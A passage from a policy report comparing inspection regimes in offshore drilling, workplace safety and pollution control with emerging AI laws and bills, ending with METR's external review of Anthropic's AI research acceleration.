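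One partial exception was a requirement that companies submit a special deepwater plan when they used unconventional technology. The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) points out that critics tend to overlook this requirement. However, it covered production and preparing a finished well for production, not drilling.

MMS had fewer people to keep the rules current. Offshore oil production had risen by 185% since 1982, while the agency's staff had shrunk by 36% since 1983, according to a consultant's report cited by the OCS Safety Oversight Board. By 2010, MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission also faulted the industry, among others, for resisting or failing to support attempts to tighten the rules and pay for more expert regulators (quoted in Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around*,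 2011).

### Why staff did not act on risks they noticed

MMS staff several times recognised risks in the design of the Macondo well, or advantages in features that BP had left out, but did not ask BP to change anything. They told the investigators that their job was to check compliance with specific requirements. One worried that he might be blamed if he recommended a design that caused problems.

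More discretion would probably not have been enough, because the staff often lacked the knowledge to use it well. BP gave a 40-word explanation for its request for a deeper cement plug. The official who approved the request spoke to BP first, but he had no training in the equipment that BP cited as its reason. His district office had one drilling engineer to review several hundred permit applications a year.

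Hammer (2010) reported in *Rig Inspectors Had Vast Gaps in Knowledge, Oil Spill Panel Finds* that members of the oil spill commission were shocked to learn that rig inspectors generally knew little or nothing about how to line and seal a well. Almost half the inspectors who answered an Interior Department survey thought they had not received enough training. Some relied on company staff to explain the technology they were inspecting. The government had difficulty attracting the most talented people because oil companies paid higher salaries, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

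An expert examiner could have learned a great deal by asking how BP handled late changes to its plans, without having to predict how the cement would fail. The investigators listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available, and at least seven of them saved time. BP had not adequately assessed the risks of its last-minute changes, and it had no systematic way to check that engineers followed its policies once drilling had begun.

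The commission's investigators doubted that more inspectors or more rules would have prevented the disaster. They argued that a regulator who adds a rule after every accident will always be behind. That is too pessimistic, because MMS could have put the blowout preventer's certificate on its checklist years earlier, and it could have required companies to define a failed pressure test without knowing anything about Macondo. But it could not have written a rule for every decision BP made in the last few days before the blowout.

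The checklist worked best where hazards were familiar and equipment failed in predictable ways. This is true of parts of AI development, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, where examiners already know how to check for many of the security weaknesses. Dangerous abilities in a new model are harder to predict, like conditions at the bottom of a new well, because past models are only a partial guide. An AI regulator would also struggle, as MMS did, to hire experts from a better-paid industry. It might also repeat MMS's mistake of recording that a company ran a test without asking whether anyone understood the result.

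### Safety management systems after the spill

In January 2011, the National Commission recommended both stricter rules and more attention to how companies managed risk. It wanted detailed standards for matters such as well design. For the riskiest areas, it also wanted each company to produce a "safety case", a structured set of documents showing that its plan for managing the risks of a particular operation was adequate. Regulators in the North Sea already used this approach.

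MMS had tried under several administrations to require documented safety management systems, but the industry opposed the idea. The agency adopted a requirement in September 2010, five months after the explosion. Companies must now have written plans and procedures for 17 subjects, including hazard analysis, safe work practices and the management of changes. The last directly addresses one of BP's main weaknesses at Macondo.

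The rule leaves most of the content to the company. For example, it requires a process for identifying hazards but does not specify what that process should involve, and it sets no specific target for reducing risk. The regulator has said that the system should not become a paperwork exercise, but an inspector could easily treat it as one by only confirming that all 17 documents exist. To learn whether the system works, she would have to pick a recent change to a well and find out who assessed it, what they concluded and whether anyone had the authority to stop the work.

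Outside auditors do much of the checking. A company must have an accredited auditor review its system within two years of starting operations and every three years after that. The Center for Offshore Safety, part of an industry association called the American Petroleum Institute, accredits the auditors and also helps companies run their systems.

An experiment in Gujarat gives some reason for concern about this arrangement. In *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to misreport pollution, while independent auditors reported it more accurately. An offshore auditor in the United States who hopes for repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient, though accreditation may help and pollution auditors in India may face different pressures.

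It is hard to tell whether the new requirement has made a major blowout less likely. Suppose that, without the requirement, a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon would happen once every 40 years on average. The chance of having none in any decade would be about 78%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that the requirement works.

Smaller accidents could provide more evidence, but the earlier records are poor. Before the disaster, the commission noted, companies had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled leaks of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among comparable countries but the lowest reported rate of injuries, which suggests that many injuries went unreported. A rise in reported accidents after 2010 could therefore mean either that safety had worsened or that companies had become more honest in their reporting.

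AI developers' safety frameworks already include some written plans of this kind. An AI regulator would have the same trouble measuring how well these plans prevent rare disasters. It could avoid one of the offshore regulator's problems by collecting near-miss reports before it needs them to judge a new rule.

### Random workplace inspections in California

Inspection against rules has a much better record in ordinary workplaces. California's safety regulator chose some eligible workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar eligible ones that the regulator had not chosen. The study compared how injuries and other outcomes changed over time in the two groups, according to the Department of Labor's description of it.

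Inspections in the California study were chosen at random, which avoids a problem in measuring bank supervision, where the riskiest firms get the most attention. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about the effect of inspection than the four-country comparison of bank supervision.

Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or business survival. A study of this size could miss small effects on jobs, but its results do not support the claim that safety inspections drive employers out of business.

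The cost figures make it less likely that inspected employers became better at hiding injuries rather than preventing them. Employers would find minor injuries easiest to hide, and hiding them would have raised the average cost of the injuries left in the records. If the injury and cost figures cover the same injuries, the average cost instead fell by about 19% (0.74 / 0.91 = 0.81).

The study shows that government inspectors can improve safety without first redesigning how a company manages risk. The inspections probably worked because the hazards were familiar. An inspector can see that a machine lacks a guard, the employer can fit one, and fewer workers get hurt. The study did not compare checklists with broader examinations of management, so it cannot show which would have prevented more injuries.

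Workplace injuries are also common enough that researchers can use injury counts to test whether inspections work, and regulators can use them to help decide where to inspect. One federal programme sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

A good injury record can be misleading where the main danger is a rare disaster. BP measured the safety performance of its Macondo managers largely by injuries and safety meetings. These figures were a poor guide to the chance of a blowout, which depended on decisions about cement, pressure and barriers.

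A regulator of AI developers could count some harms, such as security breaches or cases in which customers got past a safeguard, and test whether inspections reduced them. It could not do the same for the catastrophic harms that safety frameworks mainly address. If it judged developers only by the incidents it could count, it might repeat BP's mistake.

### How inspectors in Gujarat chose their targets

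California's results might suggest that a regulator should simply inspect more often, and an experiment in Gujarat tested that idea on industrial pollution. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random within that group, instead of sending inspectors where it thought they would do the most good. The sample contained 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments.

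Doubling the number of inspections increased compliance only slightly. The researchers suspected that the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants, so they built a statistical model of how the regulator chose its targets and how plants responded. The model used records of about 10,000 interactions between the regulator and the plants.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on a few. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. This figure comes from simulations with their model, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experiment.

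The way the regulator used its powers is part of the explanation. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the costs of regulation fell mainly on extremely polluting plants. Random visits were less likely to reach those plants, so the average inspection in the group with extra visits imposed only about half as much cost on a plant as in the other group.

The regulator did this well despite having poor information about how much each plant polluted. An official can find more extreme polluters than random visits would, even if most of his guesses are wrong. If one plant in ten is an extreme polluter, ten random visits will find one on average, while an official who guesses correctly three times in ten will find three.

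The inspector's mistakes still matter, because he will rarely visit plants he wrongly thinks are clean and so will have little chance to discover his error. Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity rating escaped scrutiny for the same reason. The researchers found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator could also choose a small share of its visits at random to learn which dirty plants it has been missing, though most of those visits will find little.

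Inspectors' knowledge produced the result in Gujarat because the plants differed so much and there were too many to inspect them all often. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a regulator could visit every one, and choosing between firms would matter less. It would still have to choose which models, safeguards and teams to examine inside each firm. Officials who return to the same developer regularly should get better at making those choices, but they would have no equivalent of the pollution measurements that can correct an environmental inspector's impressions.

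The closest equivalent for an AI examiner would be to choose most tests based on suspicion and a few at random. She might study the safeguard that seems weakest and also pull a random sample of test records from an area the developer considers safe.

### Making factories plan

The people who run factories, like inspectors, know where the risks are. Some American states have tried to use that knowledge through what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. These states required each plant to review its production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing its use or release of toxic chemicals.

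Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that plants under laws that require planning reduced their toxic chemical releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it produces less waste. This is evidence that requiring a company to plan can change what it does, even when the government does not write the plan.

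The evidence is weaker than California's in two respects. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected pollution. The plants also reported their own releases to a national inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-planning programmes, warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can verify them. It also found that such programmes could affect toxic releases and reported a significant effect from a 1990 federal law.

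A larger fall in releases does not by itself show that the benefit lasted. A plant's first review will probably find the cheapest improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or reusing a solvent. Later reviews may find less to improve, or managers may copy last year's plan and change the date. To tell which has happened, an inspector would have to ask what the plant considered, what it rejected and why, rather than only check that the plan arrived on time.

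The law probably worked because plant managers knew their own processes better than the state did and often stood to gain, since a review that reduced chemical waste could pay for itself. AI developers also know far more about their models than a regulator does, which is a reason to require them to write plans. But their plans may call for delaying a profitable release or restricting what customers can do, and managers will have less reason to carry out those parts unless someone checks.

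A regulator can measure a plant's progress in pounds of chemicals, even if the reports are imperfect, but an AI developer has no comparable total for the risk its models create. An examiner who wants to know whether the developer's planning works must look for decisions that the planning changed, such as a launch that managers postponed after a worrying test or a safeguard they strengthened before anyone outside the company complained.

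## What AI laws and bills give an examiner to check

Several governments now require AI developers to write safety plans, much as some American states made factories plan their own pollution cuts. The European Union's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Members of the US Congress have made three federal proposals, none of which is law. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the research institute CSIS describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. Lawmakers disagree much more about who may inspect a developer, what the inspector may demand, and whether a useless plan should count as a violation.

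### The European Union: broad duties and a power to test

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold.

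The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and adequately protect the model and its hardware against attack. These rules are mostly principles-based, so a developer could spend a little or a lot on security and still argue that its protection was "adequate".

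The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that fills in much of the detail. Developers can use it to show that they comply, and those that refuse it must show this some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. In it, the developer defines tiers of risk and explains which it will accept and why. When it puts a model on the EU market, it sends the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" with the results of its capability evaluations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It normally has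 to bring in independent evaluators too. It also has to report some incidents quickly, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach within five.

An examiner could check much of this item by item. She could confirm that the report arrived on time, covers all four risks and includes the work of an outside evaluator. But to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, she would have to judge how hard the evaluators had tried and whether the developer had set its tiers sensibly. The European system therefore calls for both compliance checking and risk-focused examination.

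The AI Office can request documents, including records of a developer's own tests. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code.

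The Commission can then require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

These are the strongest powers now in force in this group, and they include direct testing. But they suit an investigation of a suspected problem better than a regular examination. The AI Office can test a model only when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The articles granting these powers also give it no express right to enter a developer's offices or interview its staff, both of which bank examiners routinely do. A model that a developer uses only internally may fall outside the Act altogether, because the duties generally apply to models on the EU market.

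The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether it will use its powers to question developers' judgement or mainly to collect their documents. Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply with the duties until August 2027.

### California: published frameworks without an examiner

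California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also explain how it protects its models' weights, uses outside assessors, organises its internal oversight and manages the risks of using its models internally.

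The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger.

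SB 53 does not assign anyone to examine developers. The Office of Emergency Services receives their reports, and the state's attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions.

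*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, takes a more favourable view. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify what they disclose. This is partly meant to collect evidence for later laws, since a government that regulates too early may lock in rules that do not work.

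ARI's description better fits the current law. An official who receives a quarterly summary can notice that it is late or vague, but she cannot tell from it whether an evaluation was good. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question for the state, and the answer matters a great deal to anyone enforcing them.

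For now, the attorney general can check for compliance, meaning whether a developer published its framework, covered the required subjects and did what it promised. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives him one way to question the substance of a risk report. But a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

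### Checking a company against its own promises

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework can penalize a company for promising more. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for cyberattack skills every four months and to withhold any model that completes more than two of ten specified attacks, while another promises only to run "appropriate" tests and respond "proportionately". The first breaks its promise, and perhaps the law, if it runs a test two weeks late, but the second could run no such test for a year and its lawyers could still argue that none was appropriate. The first company's lawyers would therefore suggest that it adopt the second's wording.

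An early dispute over SB 53 was about wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this model could do. An examiner who checked only compliance would have to decide what OpenAI had meant, while one who judged risk management would ask whether the model needed the safeguards, regardless of what the framework required.

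A precise promise can also require little of a developer. A developer could promise to act only when a model can carry out an entire attack on a power grid without human help. It could then keep that promise while selling a model that can carry out most of the attack. It could also change a promise that had become inconvenient. California allows this if the developer publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in 2022, when it responded to a breach of its own risk limit by changing the assumptions in its model.

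Published frameworks have some value even without an examiner. Journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them, and a developer that weakens its framework must do so publicly. A company that sells to hospitals or banks may also win business by promising more than the law requires. These pressures work best on promises that outsiders can understand and check, but many of the most important promises concern tests that only the developer's staff see.

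Bank examiners avoid most of this problem because they also judge whether a bank's own policies are good enough, and can demand better ones. An AI law could give an official the same power, or it could set minimum requirements for every framework. In a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups went further and urged Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

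### New York: an office inside a financial supervisor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act could eventually lead to something closer to bank supervision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amendments adopted in 2026 replaced much of the original text with language modelled on California's SB 53. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers much the same subjects as in California. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

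New York's law differs from California's mainly by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file ownership statements with the office and pay fees to cover its costs. The office can write regulations and will publish annual reports. It will therefore have its own staff and income, neither of which SB 53 provides.

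DFS already employs examiners who judge risk management. Since 2017 it has also required the financial companies it regulates to assess their cybersecurity risks, base a security programme on them and certify each year that they have complied. Examiners who can tell a working programme from a well-written document would be useful in examining an AI developer, although they would need help to assess a capability evaluation.

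The RAISE Act does not instruct the office to carry out regular on-site examinations like those DFS conducts at banks. Under the law as written, the office basically checks compliance, and the developer writes most of the requirements. The office could use its regulations to ask for more evidence, or it could mainly collect forms from developers. Whom it hires in 2027 will be an early sign of which it intends.

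### Federal reviews without a federal law

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of advanced models. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration had reportedly considered making the reviews mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes the administration's current practice as, in effect, approval before release.

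The three proposals in Congress would write federal oversight of advanced AI into law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and what a developer must do before a release. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any proposal that has not passed by then.

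### The FRONTIER Act: two reviews for the largest developers

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy. Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original version with her, has not formally joined the new one.

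The July version would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The government would set minimum requirements for the framework. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had complied, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the audit.

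A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". The organisation would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and could see unredacted records at any time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this division of work because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. The two reviews closely match the compliance and adequacy reviews that Homewood and colleagues distinguish.

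Under the July version, a developer is adequate if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply because no reviewer can measure the probability of a catastrophe precisely, so the verdict could depend mostly on the estimate she chooses. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and a model that earns billions would pass easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The benefits and losses would also fall on different people.

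The developer would choose and pay its reviewer, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who tended to misreport their pollution. The bill has some safeguards against this. Reviewers would need a federal licence and could not make material misrepresentations, and Congress's auditors at GAO would report each year on the reviewers' independence. A reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But a reviewer who wanted to keep a client could still describe a serious weakness as minor, and government staff might not realise this because they would have little direct contact with the developer.

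The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for ordinary breaches and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

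These powers do not cover problems that fall between a weak framework and an emergency. Bank supervisors spend most of their time on such problems, demanding that banks correct them before they become dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reviewer could report that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, but the July summary describes no power for government officials to order specific improvements outside an emergency. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

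The new regulator would also have many duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the July version, lists among them licensing reviewers, reading incident and risk reports, setting fees, and deciding when a change to a model is large enough to matter. If the office had a small staff, it would have little time left to check the reviewers' work.

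### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. The approval criteria would determine how much an examination judged a developer's risk management. If the criteria were a list of tests and passing scores, the reviewer would mainly check compliance, but if the developer had to show that it could control the model after release, the reviewer would have to assess its staff, safeguards and monitoring.

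House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to the Targeted News Service. Because Maloy is a Republican, the draft is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. Jacobs complained that companies now write their own rules in the sponsors' announcement of an earlier outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

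Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal deployment and again before release. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

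It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop its models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. An examiner could check a limit on computing power against records of chip use. To judge whether oversight was meaningful, she would have to find out whether the people in charge understood what the AI systems were doing and had ever stopped them.

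### Approval before release or evaluators inside the company

Prior approval gives a regulator great leverage, but only until the model is released. The developer has spent heavily on the model and can't make money by releasing it until the regulator approves, so it has a strong reason to answer questions and correct weaknesses. A supervisor who finds the same weaknesses later has to persuade the company to change a product that customers already use. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found liquidity problems but never got them corrected.

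The regulator is also under pressure at that moment, because each week of delay costs the developer money. A regulator without enough experts may approve what it does not understand. The offshore regulator took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's unusual plan for a cement plug at the Macondo well. Approval also requires tests that can support it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal blueprint from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to the MONITOR Act, unless the regulator is willing to refuse approval when the tests are inconclusive.

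Approval before public release also comes too late for some risks. A developer could use a model internally for months to write code or do research, and a thief could steal its weights during that time. Evaluators inside the company could examine the model earlier and watch how staff respond to a bad result, which an outsider reading a finished risk report may never learn. This arrangement resembles the Federal Reserve's year-round examination of large banks, and it is the better design for judging how a company manages risk.

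The United States had many resident bank examiners before the 2008 financial crisis and still suffered badly. Examiners who share a building with a developer's staff are also at greater risk of regulatory capture. To reduce that risk, the government could rotate examiners between companies and have colleagues elsewhere review their conclusions, though it would need more experts.

The two designs can work together, and the SAFE AI Act combines parts of both. Its evaluators would gather evidence before a release, and the Secretary could use it to block the release. In practice, the Act differs from the MONITOR Act mainly in what happens if nobody decides. An undecided model stays off the market under a licensing system, but under a power to block it may go on sale unless it has failed to meet a required standard. The difference matters because officials often hesitate when the evidence is incomplete,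 as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did.

Timing is a serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, evaluators might not start work until July 2028. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could start evaluating the few largest developers sooner.

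The table describes the laws and bills as they stood in December 2026. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July version except where the later revision is known to differ.

| Regime | Status | Developer's main duties | Who checks, and with what access | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Commission can enforce the duties on models since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report incidents | AI Office: documents, model access, source code | Both |
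| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report on models and incidents | No regular examiner; the attorney general can sue | Mainly compliance |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, with faster incident reports and ownership statements | DFS office collects filings and writes rules; the attorney general can sue | Mainly compliance |
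| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised; not law | Publish and follow a framework; very large developers must also show that it is adequate | Private auditors and licensed reviewers; reviewers see unredacted records | Both for very large developers, compliance for other large ones |
| MONITOR Act | Bill; not law | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Depends on the criteria for approval |
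| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; not law | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company test models before internal or public use | Both |

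## METR's outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting

Outside evaluators have already worked inside an American AI developer, but only by invitation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests advanced AI models, published two documents on 5 November 2026 about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) evaluates what Anthropic told the public about this subject in August.

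The two documents together closely resemble the results of a risk-focused examination, although METR had none of a regulator's powers. Its staff concentrated on one large risk, studied internal evidence and judged whether Anthropic had described the risk accurately.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next one faster, a company may have less time to discover what a new model can do and prepare safeguards for it.

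Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in its models' pace of improvement, so that they advance as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

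Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of improvement. Suppose AI lets a researcher write the code for an experiment in a day instead of a week, but she then waits a month for the computing power to run it. She codes several times faster but gets the result only slightly sooner.

A compliance-checking examiner could confirm that Anthropic had published an estimate of its pace. To decide whether the estimate was right, she would have to choose a baseline and a measure of progress, then separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and computing power. Anthropic also writes the standard itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since the previous report.

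### What METR saw

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

This comes to about half a person-year on one question, compared with the eight person-years the Central Bank of Ireland tentatively allotted to all the risks of a firm in its top group.

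Anthropic gave METR internal data on training methods, computing power and staffing, along with test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually see only the public release date, and a model may have been helping with research for months by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR's staff neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models themselves.

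### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. METR compared how quickly these scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the new pace would be 1.9 times the old one.

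| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

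The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. Most of the other assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone is weak evidence that the pace had fully doubled. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

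Data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the internal models rule out a single sudden jump with no lasting change in pace, which someone could still argue for from public models alone. Including the internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

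Most, but not all, of the METR team accepted the overall judgement of about two times. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks with results that someone can grade. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase in pace. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% of a doubling came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. This could still meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

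Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One told METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

### What Anthropic redacted

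Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended heavily on redacted material. That material included forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, an analysis of what might slow further progress.

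Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other developers how to go faster.

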